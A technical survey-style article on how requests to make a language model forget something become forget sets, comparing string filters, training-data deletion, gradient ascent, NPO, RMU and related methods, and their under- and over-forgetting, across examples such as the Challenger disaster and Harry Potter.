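# Specifying what a language model should forget: strings, facts, inferences and concepts

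## From a request to a forget set

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some specified knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. People want to do this to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for several reasons. A private person may invoke the right to be forgotten, which data protection laws in Europe and California recognise. A publisher may object that a model recites its books. A developer may want a model to be useless to someone planning a biological attack. Training a new model without the unwanted text would meet some of these demands, but it is too expensive to do for every request. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed adjusting the existing model with a few further training steps instead, and many later methods build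 on theirs.

A request to forget something is usually a sentence in ordinary language, but an unlearning method needs a file of texts as its target. Much of what goes wrong in unlearning happens when turning the request into that file.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model is trained on a large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. The model acquires facts only through this process. If the text often says that Paris is the capital of France, "Paris" becomes the likely continuation of "The capital of France is". *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) accordingly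 treats a model's factual knowledge as the probability of an answer given a question.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the number of times a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model through its training and found that it kept both gaining and losing facts. A review of earlier research in *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that further training on "A is B" does not teach a model "B is A".

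The same review reports that factual associations seem to sit mainly in one kind of component, the MLP layers, but this doesn't show exactly where a given fact is stored. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes facts and linguistic patterns as spread together over billions of opaque parameters, which makes a single fact hard to inspect or update. A company can delete a customer from a database by removing a row, but a model's weights have no separate entry for each fact. Weights that help make one name likely after one question also help predict other names and ordinary grammar, so changing them can disturb all of these. To address this, Zhao and colleagues trained a new class of model that looks up many of its facts in an external database, where an operator can edit them. Unlearning is for models that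 have already been built without such a database.

Researchers commonly write a single fact as a fact triple of subject, relation and object. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) use the example (Tesla, chief executive officer, Elon Musk). They count a model as knowing the fact if it correctly predicts the object when a question supplies the subject and the relation. Most papers on this topic use "knowing" in this narrow, testable sense.

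### From the request to an updated model

When someone requests that a model forget something, an operator turns the request into a forget set, the texts or question-answer pairs that specify what to remove. The operator usually adds a retain set, the texts or questions on which the model should behave as before. The unlearning method uses these sets to update the model's weights, and a test then checks what the updated model still produces.

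In the original formulation of the problem, the forget set was a part of the training data specified in the request. Requests to language models often do not specify any training data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fact or a capability may derive from records that nobody can identify. When the request concerns a person or a book, the usual practice is to collect sample texts related to that person or book and unlearn those, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Choosing these texts is a problem in its own right, and they can represent the request poorly. *Confess What You Know* (2026) traces unlearning failures to forget sets that do not match what the particular model has memorised.

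Given the forget and retain sets, most methods minimise a forget loss plus γ times a retain loss, in the notation of *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025), where γ sets the weight on preservation. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and three of them are common.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, Jang and colleagues adjust the weights θ so as to maximise

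$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the token at position $t$ after the tokens before it. Normal training makes this quantity small, so making it large drives down the probability of each token in the unwanted text.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced NPO, which pushes down the same probabilities as gradient ascent but compares each with its value in the original model. The push weakens as the probability falls. With the method's parameter β set to 1, an answer that has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability receives about 2% of the push that gradient ascent would apply.

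*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection (RMU), which acts on hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model's layers pass to one another. The now standard form fixes one random vector in advance and trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, every token of the forget texts produces a hidden state close to that vector, while the retain texts produce roughly the same states as before. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) illustrates the effect with a fictitious author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. Once the states for both parents reach the same vector, the later layers cannot tell the parents apart, so the model has to answer questions about either parent in the same way.

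The weakening push in NPO addresses a defect in gradient ascent. Gradient ascent maximises a quantity with no upper limit, so it keeps pushing on an answer long after the model has stopped giving it, and Zhang and colleagues observed that models began to produce gibberish as a result. In tests by Choi and colleagues on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent alone cut accuracy on the facts the model was meant to keep from 98.9% to 12.4%. With further training on a retain set, accuracy on those facts stayed at 92.5%, but the model could still supply 66.8% of the facts it was meant to lose, down from 99.2% at the start. They had tuned the balance in favour of retention, so a more aggressive setting would have removed more of the targeted facts, presumably with more damage to the rest.

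Jang and colleagues judged whether a model had forgotten a text by comparing its performance on that text with its performance on text it had never seen. They gave the model openings of various lengths from the target sequence and measured how much of the original wording it reproduced. They also counted how many tokens it predicted correctly. A sequence counted as forgotten once both scores were no higher than the average on unseen text. This is a sensible check on recitation, but it doesn't measure whether the model can still report what the sequence said in other words. Later tests use questions instead, and their criteria for success differ. Some require the model to match one that never had the data, while others require that the fact can't be extracted by any route.

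### Too little and too much

Unlearning can fail by under-forgetting, where the target can still be obtained afterwards, for example with a reworded question, or by over-forgetting, where knowledge outside the target is damaged. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that under-forgetting is hard to prevent because people can ask for each fact in endless ways, even though the facts to remove are few. Over-forgetting is hard to prevent, they argue, because the knowledge to keep is everything else, which nobody can list.

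One of their test cases is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They asked about 25 facts, each in several forms. A direct question is "How many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart?" The reverse is "Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" An indirect question omits the name, as in "After how many seconds of flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?" They ran RMU on a small Llama model, using an older question set as training data. Afterwards, the model revealed only 4% of the facts when asked directly, but 100% when asked in reverse.

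The same experiment also produced over-forgetting. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 44% of a group of questions about the shuttle that didn't concern the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Four of the six methods tested, including RMU, reduced that to zero when used with the older question set. Some of the resulting models couldn't even identify the first repeated letter in the word "Challenger". The word appeared in the forget set but not in the retain set, so nothing in the training separated the disaster from the shuttle's name. Peleg and colleagues therefore argue that the retain set in effect defines what the forget set means.

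Li and colleagues met the same difficulty with hazardous knowledge. Their benchmark, WMDP, uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions to stand in for dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and computer security. They warned that if developers misdescribe the knowledge to remove, they will "either delete too little or too much". An early version of their method lowered a model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and left its average on a broad test of academic subjects almost unchanged. But the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology. Li and colleagues attributed this to their retain set, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, which could not separate harmless virology from the rest.

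The forget set also leaves out what the model should say instead of the content it is meant to forget. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for leaving both the scope and the replacement answer unspecified. This omission can itself cause harm. In one of Peleg and colleagues' examples, a model treated with NPO was asked about a widely reported episode in the life of the singer Britney Spears and wrongly answered with a sexual scandal.

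### A passage, a fact, a concept, an ability

Specifying what to forget is difficult partly because requests can target different kinds of things. A request may target a passage, which is a specific sequence of words; a fact, which many different sentences can state; a concept, meaning a person, work or topic and everything that belongs to it; or an ability, which is something the model can do or tends to do. Removing one of these does not automatically remove another, and often it should not.

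A model can stop reproducing passages from a work and keep most of its ability to answer factual questions about it. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested this on songs and books, with questions such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep (the cupboard under the stairs). They cut each work into short overlapping stretches and counted a stretch as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing exactly the next 100. One method, UNDIAL, trains a model towards its own predictions with the scores of unwanted tokens lowered. When applied to 50 works at a time in three models, it eliminated every extractable stretch of the requested works, while accuracy on the factual questions fell by only 2.6 percentage points on average. However, it also eliminated about 84% of the extractable stretches of other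 works, which nobody had asked to suppress.

The Challenger case is again the clearest example of the difference between facts and concepts. After Peleg and colleagues applied their own method, with training data they had built to mark the boundary, none of the 25 disaster facts could be retrieved with any of the question forms. Average accuracy on the questions the model was meant to keep answering fell only from 51.1% to 50.5%. A request to forget the concept would cover far more than those 25 facts. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) uses the example of Harry Potter. The model should lose the attributes attached to him and should not output his name even when a prompt describes him by associated facts. Deleting one fact about Potter, or one chapter of the books, would leave nearly all of what the model associates with him in place.

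Some requests target an ability and name no fact. Xu and colleagues discuss ToolDelete, a method for making a model lose its learned use of a particular software tool while it keeps its other tools. A model can also have knowledge without the corresponding ability. Li and colleagues caution that a model that scores high on their questions about hazardous knowledge may still be unable to combine the pieces into the steps of making a weapon. A method that suits one kind of target can fail on the other. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) reports that an objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity, the tendency to write abusive text, by only 2–3%, while an objective designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%.

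### An invented family

A small example makes it easier to see what a request leaves open. Suppose a model knows five facts about an invented family.

| Fact | Triple |
|---|---|
| Mara is Ilan's mother | (Ilan, mother, Mara) |
| Tomas is Ilan's father | (Ilan, father, Tomas) |
| Mara is Tomas's wife | (Tomas, wife, Mara) |
| Noor is Ilan's sister | (Ilan, sister, Noor) |
| Mara is Noor's mother | (Noor, mother, Mara) |

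Ilan asks the developer to make the model forget who his mother is. The target fact, the one to be removed, is (Ilan, mother, Mara). An operator could write a forget set with one entry, the question "Who is Ilan's mother?" and the answer "Mara". The operator could put the other four facts in the retain set, since Ilan mentioned none of them. Gradient ascent would then make "Mara" an improbable answer to that question.

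Someone could still ask the model which woman gave birth to Ilan, or who Mara's son is. They could also ask for the name of Ilan's sister and then for the name of her mother. The operator might respond by adding entries to the forget set, and could keep adding them until the model had forgotten everything about Mara, including Tomas's marriage and Noor's parentage. Ilan's one-sentence request leaves unclear which of these facts it covers, and in which wordings.

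## Lists of words and passages as targets

The quickest way to specify Ilan's request is to list the words that seem to express it. A string target is a list of words, names or passages that a program matches literally. Here, the target could be "Mara" or the whole sentence "Mara is Ilan's mother". A program can check billions of documents against such a list with little compute, and nobody has to judge what the documents mean.

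Operators use string targets in three ways. They can delete every matching text from the training data and train a model on the rest. They can search a collection of text for matches and give the results to an unlearning method as its forget set. Or they can leave the model unchanged and block any answer that contains a match.

### Names on the list

In the family example, the list might hold the single name "Mara". It matches the sentence Ilan objects to, but also "Mara is Tomas's wife", which Ilan never mentioned, and every text about another woman called Mara or the Mara River in Kenya. A program that ignores capitalization will also flag articles about the mara, a long-legged South American rodent, and if it matches parts of words too, it will flag "marathon". The list misses "Tomas's wife gave birth to Ilan", a letter that calls her Mum, and a page that misspells her name as Marra.

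The operator could flag only sentences that contain both "Ilan" and "Mara". This would exclude sentences about the Mara River or the rodent called a mara, but it would also miss "Ilan was born in May. His mother, Mara, taught chemistry", because the names are in different sentences. Checking whole pages would catch this passage, but it would also flag any school register that lists an unrelated Ilan and an unrelated Mara. Adding more words to the list also produces false matches. "Mum" would match Ilan's letters, but also millions of texts that have nothing to do with him.

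### Forgetting a word in logic

Even a list with no misses and no false matches would leave it open how much knowledge should survive the loss of a word. Logicians have an exact answer for formal languages. As Delgrande (2017) recounts in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, George Boole proposed a recipe in 1854. To forget a statement $q$ in a formula $\varphi$, write the formula once with "true" in place of $q$ and once with "false" in place of $q$, and join the two with "or":

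$$\varphi[q/\top] \lor \varphi[q/\bot]$$

In the formula "p implies q, and q implies r", p could stand for "it rained", q for "the river rose" and r for "the road closed". If q is true, the first half is automatically true and the second reduces to r. If q is false, the second half is automatically true and the first reduces to "not p". Joining the two results with "or" gives "not p, or r", which is equivalent to "p implies r". This formula no longer includes the river, but one can still conclude from the rain that the road closed.

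Lin and Reiter (1994), in *Forget It!*, carried the idea over to first-order logic, which has names for individuals and for the relations between them. They distinguished forgetting a relation, such as being a student, from forgetting a single fact, such as that John is a student. Delgrande argues that the latter is really giving up a belief, a different operation, and reserves the term "forgetting" for words. His definition covers any logic in which it is clear what follows from what:

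$$F(\Gamma, \rho) = Cn(\Gamma) \cap L_{\sigma \setminus \rho}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is a collection of sentences, $Cn(\Gamma)$ is everything that follows from it, $\sigma$ is the full vocabulary and $\rho$ is the set of words to forget. $L_{\sigma \setminus \rho}$ contains all the sentences that can be formed without those words. Forgetting therefore leaves every consequence of $\Gamma$ that doesn't use the words in $\rho$.

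If we apply this to the name "Mara", the sentence "Mara is Ilan's mother" disappears. But it still follows that Ilan and Noor have the same mother, and that she is Tomas's wife. That would satisfy Ilan if he only wanted to hide the name, but not if he wanted to hide the relationship.

Forgetting a word can also remove too much. Delgrande imagines a collection of beliefs that includes the claim that hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry flowers. Climate change has made this claim false. Forgetting the words "hummingbird" and "salmonberry" would remove it, but would also remove what the collection contains about the birds' size and colouring.

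Deleting every sentence that contains the word gives a different result. Both rain sentences mention the river, so deletion removes them and the link from rain to road. But the collection might also contain "if it rained, the stream swelled" and "if the stream swelled, the road closed", where "the stream" refers to the same river. Deletion leaves these sentences in place, and the link still follows from them.

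The result of deletion even depends on how the content is divided into sentences. In one of Delgrande's examples, a collection holds two sentences, "a" and "not b". Deleting whatever mentions b leaves "a". If the collection instead holds the single sentence "a and not b", deletion leaves nothing, although the two collections are logically equivalent. Similarly, whether a long article disappears because of one passing mention of Mara depends on how the text is divided.

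Delgrande also proves that one can get the same result as Boole's recipe in three steps. One puts the sentences into a standard form, deletes those that mention the word, and then adds whatever follows from combining pairs of the deleted sentences so that the word cancels out. Deletion on its own omits the last step.

### Blocking matching output

An output filter comes closest to forgetting a word, because Delgrande's definition of forgetting amounts to deriving every conclusion and then filtering out those that contain the word. If the filter blocks "Mara", a model can still answer that Ilan's mother is Tomas's wife, and it may have used the name internally to reach that answer.

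In logic, the new collection of sentences carries no information about the forgotten word, but a filter leaves the model's weights unchanged. A user can therefore try asking for the name with hyphens between the letters, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. Filters also commonly withhold the whole answer, including any harmless sentences in it.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) compares unlearning with a filtering baseline. On a set of questions about fictitious authors, the filtered system gives either the correct answer word for word or a fixed reply. The paper also lists replies that it counts as successful unlearning of Harry Potter. In one, a Llama 2 model denies having heard of the time-travel device that Hermione uses, and addresses the user as Hermione. A filter with "Hermione" on its list would have blocked this reply, although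 the reply reveals nothing.

### Deleting matching text before training

Removing text from the training data resembles deleting sentences from a logical theory. Once every sentence containing a word is gone, nobody can derive anything informative that contains it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models twice to test whether a language model is similarly unable to recite a passage that its training data never contained.

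Liu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 design, with up to 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 152,000 of these 50-token sequences. They removed those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

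The filter used n-gram membership, a rule that counts a passage as part of the training data if the two share at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens. The choice of n determined how much the filter removed. With n set to 50, it deleted only exact copies of a whole sequence, about 0.05% of all training tokens, and the retrained models could still complete as many as 40% of the deleted sequences. With n set to 5, it deleted any 50-token stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a target. The retrained models then completed only about 1% of the sequences, but the filter had removed roughly 31% of the training data.

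Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random selection of the surviving sequences, and in every case they found near-duplicates that the filter had missed. Some survivors came from a genealogy website, which has a page of questions about the origin and crest of the Irish McSweeney family. The site has an almost identical page for the name Ragsdale, and presumably for many others. A model that has learned the template can copy "McSweeney" from the prompt. Under the strictest filter, more of the survivors were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

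Jha and colleagues report an even simpler case. Llama-3.1-8B gives a high probability to parts of the chorus of "Drive" by The Weeknd, although the song came out in 2025, after the model. The chorus is so repetitive that the words in the prompt are nearly the same as the words to be predicted, and no deletion from the training data could have prevented this result.

Someone who knows the matching rule can also evade it on purpose. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, designed to share no n-grams above a chosen length with the original. In one variant, random tokens replaced about half of the real ones. After further training on these versions, even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce the original word for word. Cutting the text into separate chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed to produce this result, so the method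 of garbling matters, but larger models generally performed better with every method.

Many researchers treat retraining without the unwanted data as the ideal that unlearning should approximate. In the experiment, new models trained this way, with unwanted data identified by literal match, still recited some of the text. Liu and colleagues therefore caution that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a given passage.

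Deletion has worked better against a whole topic, where an operator can use a long list and tolerate many false matches. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted a model that never learned facts relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on such subjects, then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The final list of 6,178 terms included "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase", a glowing protein many laboratories use as a marker.

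A program flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training collection. O'Brien and colleagues tried deleting everything the program had flagged. As an alternative, they passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a smaller model they had trained to recognise relevant text, and deleted only those that scored above a threshold.

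On labelled test documents, the list alone flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant, depending on the test set. The 98% is probably an overestimate. Some of the relevant test documents were papers from the collection that had supplied the terms, or rewritten versions of those papers, and others were web pages that the list had already flagged. The test therefore doesn't measure how many web pages convey the same knowledge without using the terms. False matches may also make up a larger share of flagged pages on the open web than they did in the test. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the main collection, about a ninth of what the list had flagged.

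O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the different versions of the data.

| Filter applied throughout training | Relevant knowledge, multiple choice | Relevant knowledge, options not shown | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

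When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, both filters lowered their scores on both tests of relevant knowledge to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The classifier restored many harmless documents while barely increasing the models' knowledge of the material it was supposed to keep out. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant papers. They could still answer questions about it when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

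This result is much better than what the exact-match filter achieved against individual passages. A likely reason is that the list was used only to find documents, which were then deleted whole. Each deletion also removed many sentences that contained none of the listed terms, including rewordings of the same facts.

### Choosing a forget set by matching

Once a model is trained, it is too late to filter its training data, so the operator uses matches to choose what the unlearning method will work on. In an early example, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used a word list to rewrite the forget set itself. They wanted a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books, but saw that gradient ascent would often reduce the wrong knowledge. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", making "Harry" less likely would mainly damage what the model has learned about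 the phrase "my name is".

Eldan and Russinovich had OpenAI's GPT-4 pick out about 1,500 distinctive terms from passages of the Harry Potter books and give each an ordinary replacement. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The simplest way to use these pairs would be to swap the names inside the model, so that it processed "Harry" as though it were "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", and they rejected the swap because it would leave the model's knowledge intact. A user could make the same swap in the question and translate the answer back.

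So they ran the original model on the translated text, recorded its predictions there, and trained it to make those predictions on the untranslated text. To deal with words that still gave the books away, they also trained a copy of the model further on the books and penalised whatever the copy favoured. In their notation, $v$ is the list of scores for all possible next tokens, and the scores they trained towards were

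$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}),$$

where the reinforced scores come from the further-trained copy, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and α was 5. With the dictionary alone, they could reach the same degree of forgetting only by doing more damage to the model's general abilities.

After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero. But when asked to name famous fictional schools, the model still listed Hogwarts first. The authors expected the method to also remove knowledge from other sources, such as the Wikipedia article about the books. They doubted that it would carry over easily to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive terms and more abstract ideas. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*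 (2024) later found that asking questions in Russian readily recovered facts about Harry Potter after unlearning.

Eldan and Russinovich already had the books they wanted a model to forget. An operator who wants to suppress one song in a model trained on trillions of tokens may also need to find the text from which the model learned the song. Jha and colleagues call turning a request into a forget set "forget set curation". They built a benchmark for it, CleanSlate, from 50 books, most from the free library Project Gutenberg, and 4,616 songs that appeared on Billboard's annual Hot 100 charts between 1970 and 2025.

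The search is difficult because a work's words spread well beyond its official copies. Jha and colleagues use the term "corpus footprint" for all the documents and passages that could help a model recite a work. They found lines from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob, and a food review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich. In one collection of training text, exact matches of five or more words, spread over at least 147 documents, covered 94% of the song's lyrics.

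A work's footprint can also include text older than the work. "Red Terror", another song by The Weeknd, quotes a poem from 1910, so about a fifth of the song appeared, in matches of seven words or more, in text collected before its release. Unlearning every match for the song would mean unlearning part of the poem. These counts also understate the footprint, because a difference in spacing or capital letters can break a match, and paraphrases and translations are not counted.

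Jha and colleagues compared two kinds of search. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rarer words more weight. They ran it on two collections, one from the main phase of training and one from a later phase. Exact-substring search finds the longest stretches of a work that appear letter for letter in a collection. As a check on both, they also built a forget set directly from the requested work's text, cut into the same stretches that the test would later use. This shows what happens when the forget set contains exactly the tested passages, though it isn't a realistic way to handle a request.

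They then applied SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, to six models with 7 to 32 billion weights. With each of the three searches, SimNPO on average cut the number of extractable stretches by about 21% in the requested works and by 23% to 26% in works nobody had asked about. With direct selection, it cut the number by 99.4% in the requested works and 86.3% in the others, but it also lowered the average score on a demanding set of reasoning tasks by 16 percentage points.

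The results behind these averages vary widely. With BM25 on text from the main phase, the reduction in requested works ran from 1% in the smallest model to 43% in the largest. Llama-3.1-8B lost 29% of its extractable stretches from requested works but 51% of those from all other works, which were not the target.

Jha and colleagues also ran UNDIAL and RMU with the same forget sets on three of the six models. Without these results, one would probably blame the searches for finding the wrong text. Each cell below gives the average reduction in extractable stretches, first for the requested works and then for the others.

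| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, main training phase | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| BM25, later phase | 6.8% / 20.1% | 92.9% / 86.5% | 37.4% / 48.2% |
| Exact substrings, later phase | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| Direct selection | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

Unlearning with the BM25 results achieved 10.5% under SimNPO and 98.2% under UNDIAL, so the search had found enough text to suppress the works. Some of the gap may come from the settings, since SimNPO made one pass through each forget set and UNDIAL made two. The forget sets also differed in size. For Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 on the main phase supplied 2,901 examples and direct selection supplied 8,513, so direct selection led to many more weight updates. Its figures therefore reflect the amount of text as well as its relevance.

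The RMU averages are also misleading because they combine very different results across models. With the first BM25 set, RMU cut the requested works by 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and by less than 2% in the other two models. The Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell from 51% to about 2%, so the damage extended well beyond the songs.

None of the combinations suppressed the requested works and spared the rest. In logic, forgetting a word or deleting the sentences that contain it leaves every other sentence in the collection unchanged. A forget set only supplies examples for an update, and that update changes weights on which other texts also depend. Jha and colleagues suggest that the damage spreads because the works overlap too much in the training data. The retain set may also have contributed, since in every run it consisted of 1,646 extracts from Wikipedia, which presumably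 contain few song lyrics. The retain set also contributed when Li and colleagues' model lost introductory virology.

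## The same fact in other words

Ilan wants the model to forget who his mother is, however the fact is phrased. The operator can therefore make the target a paraphrase class, meaning all expressions with the same content as (Ilan, mother, Mara). The forget set is still a finite file, but its entries are now samples from that class. Unlearning succeeds only if the model also fails on paraphrases that are not in the file.

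This needs a rule for what counts as the same content. A strict rule is that two statements belong together if each follows from the other through knowledge of language alone. With $L$ for that knowledge and $\vdash$ for "it follows that", statements $s$ and $t$ are in the same class when

$$L \cup \{s\} \vdash t \quad \text{and} \quad L \cup \{t\} \vdash s.$$

A question can be treated as the statement one gets by filling in its answer.

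### Where the class ends

| Variation | Example | What it takes besides the target fact |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Who is Ilan's mum? | Only English |
| Translation | Qui est la mère d'Ilan ? | Only French |
| Multiple choice | Is Ilan's mother (A) Tomas, (B) Mara or (C) Noor? | Nothing, but other facts can stand in for it |
| Reversed question | Who is Mara's son? | That Ilan is male |
| Description | Who is the mother of Noor's brother? | That Ilan is Noor's brother |

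The synonym and the translation only reword the fact. Synonyms still need some care, since "Mara gave birth to Ilan" would be false if Mara is his mother by adoption. The multiple-choice item also has the same content, but a model could choose "B" by ruling out Ilan's father and sister, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model still has the target fact.

The reversed question, "Whose mother is Mara?", is a borderline case. It uses only the same triple, but it has two correct answers, Ilan and Noor. Asking for Mara's son narrows this to Ilan, but also requires knowing that he is male. The description is clearly outside the class, because answering it requires combining two facts about the family.

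The rule defines which versions the operator should count as the same fact, but a model may not treat them alike. Models that learn a fact in one direction don't automatically learn it in the other, so a question that is logically equivalent to the original may depend on different associations in the weights. Operators have to test how far unlearning spreads across the equivalent versions.

### One fact in four formats

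In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) use the term "form-dependent bias" for a method's tendency to remove a fact in the format used for unlearning but much less in other formats. They worked with the 200 famous people in RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge. Models already know about these people from their original training, so researchers don't have to teach them invented facts first.

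Ye and colleagues released a benchmark called ORT, which has questions about each person in four formats. The first is a simple question, and the second is a sentence with a blank. The third covers the same knowledge as the blanks, but it is multiple choice, so the model answers with a letter. In the fourth, the model answers the simple questions one character at a time. Ye and colleagues assumed that the user asks only plain questions, without tricks.

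They tested four common methods. Rejection tuning trains the model on question-answer pairs in which the answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know". Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains it to refuse, while making its original answer less likely. Gradient ascent and NPO work on running text about the person. The table shows how far each method lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, relative to the original model. The last row is the remedy Ye and colleagues propose.

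| Method | Simple question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 48.9% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| NPO | 46.8% | 53.4% | 19.6% | 17.3% |
| ROCR | 71.5% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 28.7% |

Ye and colleagues distinguish two types of failure. In cross-task transfer failure, a method becomes less effective as the format differs more from the one used in unlearning. Rejection tuning and DPO show this most clearly, since they train on questions and do best on them. In unseen token generalization failure, the correct answer consists of tokens whose probability the method never lowered. For example, gradient ascent on texts about Stephen King can make "1947", his year of birth, an unlikely continuation, but it does not directly affect the letter "A" when "A" stands for 1947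 in a list of options.

The multiple-choice column makes the failure look somewhat worse than it is. If the items had four options, a model that knew nothing would still give the correct letter a probability of about 25%, so forgetting everything would lower the score from 71.5% to 25%, a fall of only 65%. Of the probability above 25%, rejection tuning removed about 9% and gradient ascent about 31%, still much less than they removed on the blanks.

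Some of the apparent forgetting is also not specific to the target. Rejection tuning lowered the probability of correct answers to simple questions by 48% for knowledge the model was supposed to keep, so the model had partly learned to refuse questions in general. In a Mistral model, NPO cut spelled-out answers by 80% for the targets and 72% for everything else, which means the model had mostly become worse at spelling out answers.

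The proposed remedy, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), aims at what the formats have in common, which is the person. It changes one matrix in one MLP layer so that the model processes "Stephen King" as though it had read "Donald Trump". Ye and colleagues run five sentences containing King's name through the model and average the layer's internal activation at the end of the name. They also average the hidden states that the two names produce, $h_f$ for King and $h_t$ for Trump. If the layer's original output for King is $v_f$, the new output should be

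$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f).$$

They then solve directly for a change to the matrix that produces $v_r$ from King's activation. To protect other knowledge, they restrict the change to directions that barely affect the activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The edit takes seconds and involves no training.

ROCR had the largest effect on Llama in all four formats, and it lowered the probability of correct answers about other people by at most 7.8%. But its effect varied from 71% on simple questions to 25% on multiple choice, so it reduced the dependence on form but didn't remove it. ROCR is also too broad for removing a single fact. Redirecting Ilan's name to someone else's would hide his father and sister as well as his mother, and the model might attribute the other person's family to him.

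### Aliases, reversals and a further step

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, draw the boundary more widely than the strict rule does. When a model unlearns the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", they expect it to fail on four kinds of related question:

- a rephrased question, "Which person is Prince Charles's son?"
- a question with another name for the subject, "Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?"
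- a reversed question, "Who is the father of Prince William?"
- a question that needs one more step of reasoning, "When is Prince Charles' son's birthday?"

Only the rephrased question is a pure rewording. The one with the full name requires knowing that both names belong to the same man. The birthday question requires William's date of birth, which the model should still give when someone asks about William directly. Reversing a question can also change how many correct answers it has, because Charles has two sons but William has one father.

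Their benchmark, UGBench, compares 13 methods on invented authors, Harry Potter and ZsRE, a set of real-world facts. Wang and colleagues (2026) later extended the comparison to 15 methods. They also propose PERMU, a method meant to suppress every way of giving the answer instead of one listed answer.

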